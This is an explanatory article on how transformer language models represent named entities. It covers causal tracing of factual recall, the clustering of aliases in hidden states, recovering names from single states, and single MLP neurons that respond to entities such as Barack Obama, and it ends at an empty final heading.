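# How language models represent named entities, and whether identity survives a changed description

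## Names, descriptions and identity: the background

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is about particular people, places, organisations and things, and writers usually refer to each of them in more than one way. The American musician Prince appears as "Prince", "Prince Roger Nelson" and "the founder of Paisley Park Records". Someone who knows his career understands that all three refer to one man, and that a fact about him holds whichever words a writer chose. Researchers who study entities in language models investigate whether, and how far, something inside a model corresponds to Prince himself rather than to the letters of his name, and what happens to it when the words or the facts change.

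An *entity* is a particular person, place, organisation or thing. A *mention* is a single stretch of text that refers to an entity, so an article that prints "Prince" forty times contains forty mentions of one entity. An *alias* is another name for the same entity, as "Prince Roger Nelson" is for Prince. A *description*, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records", picks out an entity by its attributes or relations. Researchers usually write a fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object. For example, (Prince, sibling, Tyka Nelson) means that Tyka Nelson is Prince's sibling.

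Names and entities do not match one to one. "Prince" can mean the musician, his 1979 album or a royal rank. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) call this mention ambiguity and give the example of "Obama", which may mean Barack or Michelle. They call the opposite problem mention variability, as when "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" name the same rugby team. A system that relied on spelling alone would merge the man with the album and separate "Prince" from "Prince Roger Nelson". Surrounding words often show which Prince a sentence is about, but to connect two names with no letters in common, the model must have learned that they refer to the same entity.

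Researchers who ask whether identity survives a change may be asking any of three questions, and success on one does not guarantee success on the others.

- Does a model recognise an entity under another name or a description? One can ask for the sister of "Prince", of "Prince Roger Nelson" and of "the founder of Paisley Park Records" and compare the answers, or check whether the model's internal states for the three phrases cluster together.
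- Does an entity stay the same entity when a text changes its attributes? If Prince starts a story in Minneapolis with a guitar, flies to Paris and gives the guitar away, the story still has one Prince in it, now in Paris and without a guitar.
- Do changed stored facts follow the entity under every name? Engineers can alter a chosen fact in a trained model, a practice called *knowledge editing*. If they give "Prince" a different sister, the model's answer for "Prince Roger Nelson" ought to change as well.

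### What a name keeps and a description does not

Philosophers distinguished names from descriptions long before anyone tested the distinction on a machine. Gottlob Frege wanted to explain how "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" could both refer to Venus when people had to discover that they did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his answer was that the two expressions share a reference but differ in a further layer of meaning, which he called sense. In *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) argued that "the author of Waverley was a man" means that exactly one entity wrote *Waverley* and that this entity was a man. The description therefore adds a condition to the sentence and does not name anyone. This is why George IV could wonder whether Scott was the author of *Waverley* without wondering whether Scott was Scott. Russell also observed that anyone who knows the words "author",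 "of" and "Waverley" can work out what the description means, but that knowing every other word in the language does not reveal the meaning of "Scott". Both men still treated ordinary names as closely tied to descriptions that speakers have in mind.

Saul Kripke attacked that tie between names and descriptions in lectures he gave in 1970, which became the book *Naming and Necessity*. He defined a *rigid designator* as an expression that picks out the same object in every possible world, meaning every way things might have gone. Speaks (2005), in *Kripke's attack on descriptivism*, explains the test with the example that someone other than Nixon might have been US President in 1970, but nobody other than Nixon might have been Nixon. "Nixon" is therefore rigid, unlike "the US President in 1970". A few descriptions, such as "the sum of 3 and 5", are rigid too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's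 *Rigid Designators* gives an example of the same contrast over time. "Hesperus" names Venus on every night of the year, whereas "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" stops picking out Venus on a night when a comet outshines it. A name also still refers to its bearer when speakers have false beliefs about that bearer. Many people wrongly think that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, but they are still talking about Einstein.

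These distinctions determine the correct answers in the experiments. Suppose that a text, or an edit to a model's stored facts, makes Prince a citizen of Canada instead of the United States. "Prince" should still pick out the same musician, with the same sister and albums. "The country Prince was a citizen of" should now pick out Canada, and a question about that country's capital should get the answer Ottawa. A description of a past deed, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records", behaves much like a name over time, because later events cannot change who founded the label. But if an edit makes someone else the founder, the description should pick out that person, while "Prince" should still pick out the musician. The experiments do not depend on whether a model's words refer to anything in the world in Kripke's sense, which is a separate dispute.

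### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one tokeniser splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model looks up a learned list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each token, then revises it according to context over a stack of *layers*. The revised list for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the example of "play", which starts from a single embedding but ends up with different representations in "the children play" and "theatrical play".

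Each layer makes two additions to the hidden state. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's *attention* block and $m$ from its feed-forward block, or *MLP*.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one token to another. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head scores how well the hidden states at other positions match the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted mixture of transformed hidden states to the current position. In the usual left-to-right models, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. In "Prince Roger Nelson", the hidden state at "Prince" therefore cannot reflect the two words that follow. The model has the whole name available only at "Nelson",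 so most experiments on entities take their measurements at the last token of a mention.

The MLP works on each position separately. One can write its output as a sum over *neurons*:

$$m = \sum_k \sigma(u_k \cdot h)\, v_k,$$

with $h$ as the incoming hidden state and $\sigma$ as a simple nonlinear function. As Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, describe it, a neuron is a pair of vectors. One of them, $u_k$, detects a pattern in the hidden state; the other, $v_k$, is what the neuron writes back when the pattern is present. (Many recent models compute the strength of the write in a slightly more complicated way, but the division into detecting and writing is the same.) After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state at the final token by a matrix that yields a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities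 for the next token.

### Two kinds of evidence about hidden states

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. To probe for Prince, one would collect hidden states from many mentions of many people, label each with the right person, and test whether the classifier identifies new mentions correctly. Sakata and colleagues did this for a large set of entities, and a linear classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of about 0.9. So the hidden states contain easily extracted information about which entity a mention refers to.

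Evidence from probes is correlational. A probe might identify Prince perfectly from information that no later layer uses. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, give this as the reason the field moved from probing towards interventions.

The main intervention is *activation patching*, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run and checks whether the output changes. Choe and colleagues use a form of it called causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Take the prompt "Prince Roger Nelson has a sister named", to which the right continuation is "Tyka". In the clean run the model processes the prompt as it stands. In the corrupted run the experimenters add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, with a magnitude three times the standard deviation of subject embeddings, so that the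 model loses track of whom the prompt concerns. They then repeat the corrupted run with one hidden state restored to its clean value. The *indirect effect* of that hidden state is the gain in the probability of the right answer:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Tyka}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Tyka}).$$

If restoring the state at "Nelson" in layer 10 raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.40, its indirect effect would be 0.38, and one could conclude that this state carries much of the information the model needs about the subject.

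Different interventions support different conclusions. Suppressing a component tests whether it is necessary. If the model then mostly fails to recall facts about Prince but still recalls facts about other musicians, the component was necessary for Prince in particular. Adding the component's activity while the model processes a prompt that never names Prince tests whether that activity is sufficient for recalling those facts. Yona and colleagues run both tests on single neurons. As a control, they also inject the activity of neurons associated with a different entity, since any strong enough intervention might alter the output.

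Causal evidence has limits too. A model may route information around a blocked component, which makes the component look less important than it is. Knowing where a fact has its effect is also not enough to determine where to change it. Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that edits to weights can succeed in places other than those identified by tracing methods.

### How a model recalls a fact

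Most later work on factual recall starts from the account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). The paper is now three years old, and it studied two models that were already small for the time: GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each model, Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 prompts from the CounterFact collection, keeping only those that the model completed correctly. Their example is "Beats Music is owned by", with "Apple" as the answer. The prompt about Prince's sister has the same structure. "Prince Roger Nelson" is the subject, the remaining words express the relation, and the model has to produce the answer at the final token, "named".

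To find out when information about Prince reaches the final token, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from that token to selected earlier ones, over a window of several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens cut it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. In the Prince prompt, the final token would therefore first receive the information that the question concerns a sister, and then information from "Prince Roger Nelson".

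By that point the hidden state at "Nelson" would hold much more than a name. Geva and colleagues took the hidden state at the last subject token, applied the projection that normally produces next-token scores, and inspected the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Stark" and "armor", and for the American football player Joe Montana they included "NFL" and "quarterback". They then measured the share of the 50 tokens that also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. The embeddings could not account for this, since averaging a subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL gave a share of only about 4%.

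Geva and colleagues call this build-up *enrichment*, and they traced it mainly to the MLPs. Zeroing the outputs of the early MLPs over ten consecutive layers at the last subject token reduced the share of related words by about 88% on average, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. The measure counts related words, not correct facts. GPT-2 XL's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", so an enriched hidden state looks more like a collection of associations than a record of facts about the person.

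The model has to pick one of these associations. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, some attention block added a vector to the final position whose top-scoring token was exactly the answer the model went on to give. MLPs did so in 31.3%. The answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the subject's own hidden state at the moment of extraction, so the attention blocks were not just copying whatever stood out most there. The relation already present at the final position is the natural candidate for what guided the selection. Extraction also depended on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues substituted subject states from early layers, before enrichment, the rate of extraction dropped by up to half.

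A large causal effect supports the claim that MLPs enrich the last subject token. The evidence that attention heads store pairs of subjects and attributes in their own weights is weaker, since Geva and colleagues found a head with the matching pair in only 30% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. Nearly a third of the prompts showed no extraction by attention. The sample also includes only prompts that the model answered correctly, so it doesn't directly show what goes wrong when a model answers incorrectly.

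Later work supports the same broad picture, but suggests that the roles of attention and MLPs vary between models. Choe and colleagues repeated the main experiments on 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters, from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In GPT models and most LLaMA models, early MLPs at the last subject token again mattered most. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, early attention layers had a large effect, which Choe and colleagues take as a sign that these models store facts there instead. A weaker conclusion is also possible. In one test, they restored a hidden state but returned a single module's contribution to its corrupted value. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, doing this to the most influential attention layers reduced the benefit of restoration by 8%, compared with 84% for the most influential MLP layers. Choe and colleagues reply that information can flow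 around a severed attention layer, and when they zeroed the outputs of early attention, recall in the Qwen models did drop substantially. Together, the tests suggest that both attention and MLPs contribute to recall in Qwen models. Models within a family can also differ. In the zeroing test, LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention, while the larger LLaMA-3.1-8B depended on early MLPs.

The subject's position seems to matter in models other than left-to-right ones too. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports patching experiments on a masked diffusion model, which fills in blanks using the text on both sides. Restoring hidden states at the subject had a strong effect through roughly the first 24 layers, while restoring them at the blank had almost none. This pattern reversed between about layers 25 and 28.

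All of this work traces recall from a name. An alias adds a complication, because "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" end in different tokens, and the early layers have to build up much the same associations from each. A description is harder. In "The founder of Paisley Park Records has a sister named", the last subject token is "Records", which ends the name of a company. Enrichment there could be expected to bring up the label's artists and home city rather than the founder's family. To produce "Tyka", the model must first identify Prince as the founder, and the standard account doesn't include that step.

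## Different names for one entity: do their internal states cluster?

If a model's early layers build much the same associations for "Prince" as for "Prince Roger Nelson", the hidden states for the two names should lie close together. The state for "Prince" in a sentence about the 1979 album of that name should lie elsewhere. Sakata and colleagues measured how far this holds in five models: GPT-2, Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. These models date from 2019 to 2024 and are well behind current ones.

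The sentences come from ZELDA, a dataset for training systems to identify which entity a name refers to. Each mention is labeled with the correct entity. Sakata and colleagues dropped entities with fewer than five occurrences, which left about 164,500 sentences and 7,877 entities. These entities appear under 24,289 different wordings, or roughly three each.

### From a sentence to a point

A left-to-right model cannot use the words that follow a name, so Sakata and colleagues gave it each sentence twice in a row and took the hidden state at the last token of the mention in the second copy, when the model had already processed the whole sentence. The scores may therefore overstate how well a model has identified an entity when it first processes the name in ordinary text. Some of the clustering may also reflect the sentence's topic, since sentences about one basketball team tend to resemble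 each other whichever name they use.

Each hidden state is a list of 768 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. Sakata and colleagues reduced it to 20 with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds directions that separate different entities while keeping mentions of the same entity together. They did this because their score compares each mention with the average position of each entity's mentions, and every mention is included in its own entity's average. With thousands of dimensions, that is enough to make the right average the nearest one, even for random vectors. Random vectors with 4,096 dimensions scored 0.99 out of 1, higher than Llama-2 7B's real hidden states at 0.93. With 20 dimensions, the random vectors scored 0.01 and Llama-2 7B scored 0.91.

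### Purity and inverse purity

The score starts from the average position, or *centroid*, of each entity's mentions. Each mention then joins the cluster of whichever centroid is nearest. Write $\mathrm{Class}(e)$ for the mentions that really refer to entity $e$, $\mathrm{Cluster}(e)$ for the mentions nearest to its centroid, and $N$ for the total number of mentions. Then

$$\mathrm{Purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \max_c |\mathrm{Cluster}(e) \cap \mathrm{Class}(c)|,$$

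$$\mathrm{IP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e |\mathrm{Cluster}(e) \cap \mathrm{Class}(e)|.$$

Inverse purity (IP) is the share of mentions that land nearest to their own entity's centroid. Purity is more lenient, because it credits a cluster with its most common entity, even if that is the wrong one. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{Purity} \cdot \mathrm{IP}}{\mathrm{Purity} + \mathrm{IP}}.$$

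Take six invented mentions, and suppose that one dimension is enough to place them.

| Mention | Refers to | Position | Nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prince Roger Nelson" | musician | 0 | musician |
| "Prince Roger Nelson" | musician | 1 | musician |
| "the 1979 album" | album | 3 | musician |
| "Prince" | musician | 7 | album |
| "Prince" | musician | 8 | album |
| "Prince" | album | 9 | album |

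The musician's centroid is (0 + 1 + 7 + 8)/4 = 4, and the album's is (3 + 9)/2 = 6. Each cluster contains two mentions of the musician and one of the album, so purity is (2 + 2)/6, or 0.67. Only three mentions are nearest to their own centroid, so IP is 0.5, and F1 is 0.57. The score is low because the positions follow spelling, which puts the three mentions spelled "Prince" side by side. If the musician's two "Prince" mentions moved to 2 and 3, and "the 1979 album" moved to 10, all three scores would be 1.

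### Ambiguous names and variable names

Llama-2 7B scored an overall F1 of 0.91, but FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context, scored 0.85 on the same data, level with GPT-2. Wording alone is evidently enough to sort most of the corpus, which makes the 0.91 less impressive than it looks. Cases with misleading wording are more informative, and Sakata and colleagues graded these in two ways.

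They measured the ambiguity of a name by the entropy of the entities it refers to,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the name's occurrences that refer to entity $i$. "Ohio" refers to the state 198 times and to the Ohio River 12 times, which gives an entropy of about 0.22 with natural logarithms. "Oxford" refers to the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each, which gives about 1.20. A model that merges two people under one ambiguous name could also mix up their lives, a problem that returns with invented biographies.

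Variability belongs to an entity and measures how much its names differ in spelling. For two names, one counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, then divides by the length of the longer name. The variability $D$ is the average over all pairs of the entity's names:

$$D = \frac{2}{|M|(|M|-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{L(m_i, m_j)}{\max(|m_i|, |m_j|)},$$

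where $M$ is the set of names and $L$ is the number of edits. "Emmy" and "Emmys" differ by one edit in five characters, or 0.2. "Prince" becomes "Prince Roger Nelson" after 13 insertions, and the longer name has 19 characters, so this pair scores 0.68.

Sakata and colleagues plotted F1 against each kind of difficulty and reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the average F1 from easy cases to hard ones. This differs from the AUC used to evaluate classifiers, where 0.5 means guessing. The table gives the AUC at each model's best layer.

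| Source of the vectors | Ambiguous names | Variable names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| FastText | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| One random vector per wording | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| One random vector per occurrence | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the ambiguity scores group the data by name and the variability scores by entity. The 0.67 in the last row is an artefact, because giving every occurrence of "Obama" its own random vector separates Barack from Michelle by chance.

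On ambiguous names, the language models do far better than any method that ignores context. On variable names, the larger models have a clear lead, but GPT-2 is only 0.05 ahead of FastText, so the evidence that models cluster different names for one entity comes almost entirely from the four models with 7 billion parameters or more. All the models' scores dropped noticeably once variability passed 0.8, where an entity's names have little in common. Llama-2 7B's F1 was 0.5 in such cases, which include the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés".

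### How the clusters form and loosen across layers

At layer 0, before the model has processed any context, the last token of "Prince Roger Nelson" has the same vector as the last token of "Willie Nelson". Llama-2 7B's AUC at that layer is therefore low, at 0.38 for ambiguous names and 0.29 for variable ones, but it rises to 0.87 and 0.82 by layer 8 of 32. In a plot of mentions of "Georgia", the country and the US state overlap at layer 0 and form separate groups at layer 8.

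Grouping different names for one entity takes more layers than separating entities that share a name. For ambiguous names, the score reaches 0.81 after one layer and rises little after that. For variable names, the score is only 0.47 after one layer and takes about four more layers to pass 0.8. A plausible reason is that a few words of context can be enough to distinguish an album from a musician, whereas matching "Taugrés" to Saski Baskonia requires an association that the model learned in training.

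After layer 8, the AUC for ambiguous names dips slightly and ends at 0.88, while the AUC for variable names falls to 0.76 at layer 16 and 0.64 at layer 32. The other three large models show a similar decline for variable names. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with the representation of the entity. The late hidden states group different names for one entity less well than earlier ones do, though they still distinguish entities that share a name.

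This decline also partly answers the most serious objection to the method, which is that LDA uses the entity labels to choose its 20 dimensions. A high score therefore shows that some projection separates the entities, but not that this separation is the most prominent pattern in the hidden states. The random vectors do not show how much LDA can inflate a score, because Sakata and colleagues generated them directly in 20 dimensions. The FastText vectors did go through LDA, but they start with 300 dimensions, which gives LDA less room to find a projection that separates the entities than the 4,096 of Llama-2 7B. However, layer 32 has the same labels and number of dimensions as layer 8 and scores much lower on variable names, so the differences between layers are firmer evidence than the absolute scores.

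### Clusters and answers

Similar hidden states would matter little if the model still gave different answers for each name, so Sakata and colleagues had Llama-2 7B complete sentences such as "[X] was founded in" for 20 organisations with similar names and 20 with very different ones. Consistency, measured as how often an organisation's most common answer came up across its names, averaged 71% for organisations with similar names and 39% for those with different ones. Some of the inconsistent answers were close, such as 1847 for "Holy Cross Brothers" and 1845 for "Brothers of Holy Cross".

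But the groups contain different organisations, and those with very different names may also be more obscure or may have more names to disagree over. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the fact and the question fixed and changing only the subject's name. Across 13 models, changing the name often turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Answers were least consistent for alternative names and abbreviations. Sometimes a model failed when given an entity's standard Wikipedia title but succeeded with another name.

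Sakata and colleagues used only English sentences, so they could not compare across languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models rarely give consistent answers in two languages when they fail to map the entities involved into a shared space, though this too is a correlation.

In one test, Sakata and colleagues intervened on Llama-2 13B. They asked it which of two entities "X" referred to, such as San Diego or San Francisco, and replaced the hidden state at "X" with the state from a real mention of one of them. The wrong option was always the entity with hidden states closest to those of the right one, such as Nissan for Tesla. With states from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Later layers can therefore use such a state to identify the entity when the prompt requires it. The test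 does not show that they do this when the model recalls a fact, and accuracy was only slightly higher for entities with better-separated states (a correlation of 0.18). Suppressing single neurons tests recall more directly. In such tests, Yona and colleagues found the same neuron for most spellings of "Barack Obama".

### Regenerating a name from one hidden state

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) examined how much of a name a single hidden state contains, whereas clustering compares states with each other. They took the state at the last token of a mention, such as "Nelson" in "Prince Roger Nelson", and fed it back into the same model in place of an ordinary input embedding. They also supplied a vector trained to make the model write out the full name. They trained one such vector per layer and did not change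 the model's weights. The names came from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of labelled sentences, and the models were from the Pythia and Phi families, with up to about 7 billion parameters.

The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, and middle layers worked best. When the model also received the original sentence, and could copy the name from it, Phi-2 reached 93%. As a control, Morand and colleagues trained new vectors to recover random three-token sequences from the last token. Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of these without the sentence and 19% with it. Morand and colleagues conclude that models have specific mechanisms for entities.

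A simpler explanation for part of the result is that a model can recover many names because it has memorised which words usually precede "brot" or "Nelson". Phi-2 reproduced 33% of names from only the raw embedding of the last token, which contains no information about the tokens before it. Frequency in training text also mattered more than the number of tokens in the name. Random sequences do not control for memorisation because the model has not memorised them. Common phrases that are not names, such as "on the other hand", would be a fairer comparison.

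The failures are more relevant to identity. From the state for "Rangoon", Phi-2 produced "Yangon", another name for the same city, and from "Major" it produced "John Major". Exact matching counts both as errors, although both outputs name the right entity. In other cases, the model produced a different entity of the same kind. "Roberto Mancini" became "Carlo Mazzone", another Italian from football, and "Wenchang" became "Changsha", another Chinese city.

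Morand and colleagues also found that the best vector for recovering a name is not the best for recovering facts. They used 50 examples to train a linear map from a landmark's hidden state to its country's, and the model then named the right country in 74% of new cases. Averaging the states over all the tokens of a landmark's name made the name easier to regenerate but the country harder to find. In the hidden state, the spelling of a name is partly separate from what the model has learned about its bearer. This separation is necessary for two aliases to lead to the same facts.

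Both studies work mainly with names. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) makes this point in *Before the Word* about Morand and colleagues, whose input is always a mention of the entity, never a description. Their closest approach to a description is a single demonstration with the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark". At "Lights", their method reads out "City of Lights" from layer 6 of Phi-2 and "Paris" from layers 26 and 32. But such a common nickname may work like any other name, with its own learned link to Paris. A description like "the founder of Paisley Park Records" is harder, because the model may have to work out who is meant from its parts.

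## Single neurons that respond to one person or place

Clustering compares whole hidden states, while Yona and colleagues looked for single MLP neurons that respond to one entity and that the model needs to recall facts about it. Their main model is Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024. It has 28 layers of 18,944 MLP neurons each, or about 530,000 in total.

The idea that a single neuron could represent one person began as a joke in neuroscience. Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) recounts a 1969 MIT lecture in which Jerome Lettvin described a fictional neurosurgeon who erased a patient's every memory of his mother by deleting the one brain cell that coded for her. The surgeon then searched for "grandmother cells". Researchers who recorded from single neurons in awake patients later found some that responded to one person, such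 as the actress Jennifer Aniston. But Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* argues that finding one such neuron strongly suggests there are others for the same person, because researchers would be unlikely to find the only one among billions. Researchers don't have to rely on that inference in a language model, because they can record every neuron and alter any of them.

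### Finding the neuron

To find a neuron for an entity, Yona and colleagues kept the name fixed and varied the attribute, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". The attribute comes before the name, so it can affect the hidden state at "Trump", but a neuron that responds to Trump himself should be about equally active in all of these prompts. In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues had instead paraphrased a single fact, which finds neurons tied to that fact. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* describes a search in Llama-2 models for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the entity.

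For each prompt, Yona and colleagues recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. The activation is the number by which the neuron multiplies its output vector. Some neurons are always more active than others, so the raw numbers are not comparable. Yona and colleagues therefore standardised each activation $a$:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the neuron's mean activation and standard deviation over 399 unrelated prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". They then gave each neuron a stability score:

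$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

Both formulas also add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate for that entity.

Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 on the unrelated prompts, and is 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 on three prompts about Prince. The standardised values for those three prompts are 8, 9 and 10. The table compares this neuron with two other invented neurons.

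| Neuron | "The origin of Prince" | "The age of Prince" | "The role of Prince" | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0.82 | 99 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 18 | 10 | 6.53 | 15 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.08 | 12 |

Neuron A ranks first because its activation is both high and consistent across attributes. Neuron B has the highest average activation, but it depends heavily on the attribute. Neuron C hardly varies, but it is barely more active than usual.

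The score is unreliable when there are few prompts. With only two, a neuron with values of 1.000 and 1.002 would score about 1,000, far above neuron A. Among 530,000 neurons, some will have nearly equal values by chance. Yona and colleagues list 100 templates but give two as the number of prompts per entity, and acknowledge that this can make the choice of neuron unstable.

They applied the procedure to 200 popular entities, mostly from PopQA, a collection of questions derived from Wikidata. The list has 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 other entries, largely films and television series. The 200 entities have 197 different top neurons. The score did not guarantee this, because it does not measure whether a neuron also responds to other entities, and a neuron that responded to every name could have come first every time.

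For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", a series and a film whose titles are ordinary words. Yona and colleagues point out that nothing in the architecture forces this pattern. However, the scoring method may contribute to it, because neurons score higher when they vary little with the attribute. Neurons in the first layers vary little because the hidden state at "Trump" still depends mostly on the word itself.

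### Suppressing the Obama neuron

The top neuron for Barack Obama is number 10941 in layer 2 (counting layers from 0). Yona and colleagues suppressed it by multiplying its activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They measured recall from the log-probabilities of correct answers, with 1.0 as the model's normal level and its performance on unfamiliar names as a baseline. At a factor of −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The model could still continue the prompts fluently.

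Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the neuron is necessary for recalling facts about Obama. But a factor of 0 would be enough to remove the neuron's contribution. A factor of −3 adds the reverse of that contribution at three times the strength, which could also cancel information about Obama that other neurons have added. The result shows that the neuron's output vector matters for recalling facts about Obama in particular, but it doesn't rule out that another neuron could play the same role.

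Of the 200 top neurons, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which also required that the model not break down. The pass rate was lowest for people, at 26 of 48, compared with 56 of 82 for places. Some neurons for famous people and places failed, including those for George Washington, Muhammad Ali, China and Berlin.

### Activating the neuron without the name

A harder test is whether the neuron can supply the identity when the prompt does not. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and changed the model's internal state at "X" in two steps. They first set it to an average over many entities, so that "X" looked to later layers like a name but no one's in particular. They then set the Obama neuron to

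$$m + \alpha\,(v - m),$$

where $m$ is its average value across entities, $v$ is its usual value when the prompt names Obama, and $\alpha$ is a strength. If $m$ were 0.2 and $v$ were 1.0, a strength of 1 would restore the usual 1.0 and a strength of 8 would give 6.6. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

Yona and colleagues tested the 131 neurons that passed the suppression test with 262 questions, two per entity. The model answered 109 of these correctly when given the real name, and the main comparison used only those 109. With just the average state at "X", the model answered 1.8% of them correctly. Activating the right entity's neuron raised this to 63.3%, or 69 questions, while activating a different entity's neuron left it at 1.8%. This last control is the most informative, because another famous entity's neuron should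 have worked about as well if the Obama neuron merely marked "X" as someone familiar.

The 109 questions cover 79 entities. Activating one neuron was enough for 41 of them, and activating the top five together raised the number only to 42. The suppression test had already removed the entities for which a single neuron had little effect, so this small gain is weaker evidence against multi-neuron representations than the same gain would be in an unfiltered set.

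Two choices somewhat inflate the 63.3%. For each entity, Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths from 1 to 200 and reported the best result, which gives a higher figure than a strength fixed in advance. They also counted only the first token of the answer, so a neuron that made all Obama-related words more likely could put "Michelle" among the top five without the model retrieving who his wife is. Yona and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and that the questions cover few relations. A stronger test would ask many different questions about one entity at a fixed strength and check that the answer changes with the question.

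### Other models

Yona and colleagues ran the same tests on six other models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is the main model after further training to follow instructions. Its top neuron was the same as the main model's for 190 of the 200 entities, including Obama, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test. The neurons evidently survive this kind of training, but the two models are too closely related for this to count as an independent replication.

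The next generation, Qwen3-8B, gave weaker results. Its top neurons were again mostly in early layers, but only 42 entities qualified for the activation test. The comparison of Obama with Trump was noisy, so Yona and colleagues instead showed the cleaner comparison of London with Paris, which is therefore a poor guide to the typical case.

The table compares Qwen2.5-7B with the four models from other families. Here, activation succeeds if it restores at least 30% of the probability the answer has when the prompt names the entity, and also clearly outperforms both controls. All five rows use up to five neurons per entity.

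| Model | Pass suppression, of 200 | Of these, pass activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Far fewer neurons pass the first test in OLMo-7B than in Qwen2.5-7B, but those that pass do about as well as Qwen's. Suppressing OLMo's Obama neuron also reduced recall about Trump, so its effect was less specific. In these four families, the top neurons were spread over more layers and tended to lie deeper.

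Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain why Qwen2.5 stands out, but they did not test this. Choe and colleagues attributed much of the factual recall in Qwen models to early attention, although one of their own tests on a smaller Qwen2.5 model suggested that the MLPs were responsible. The strong effects of single MLP neurons support the MLP explanation, at least for popular entities in the model Yona and colleagues studied.

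### One neuron or many

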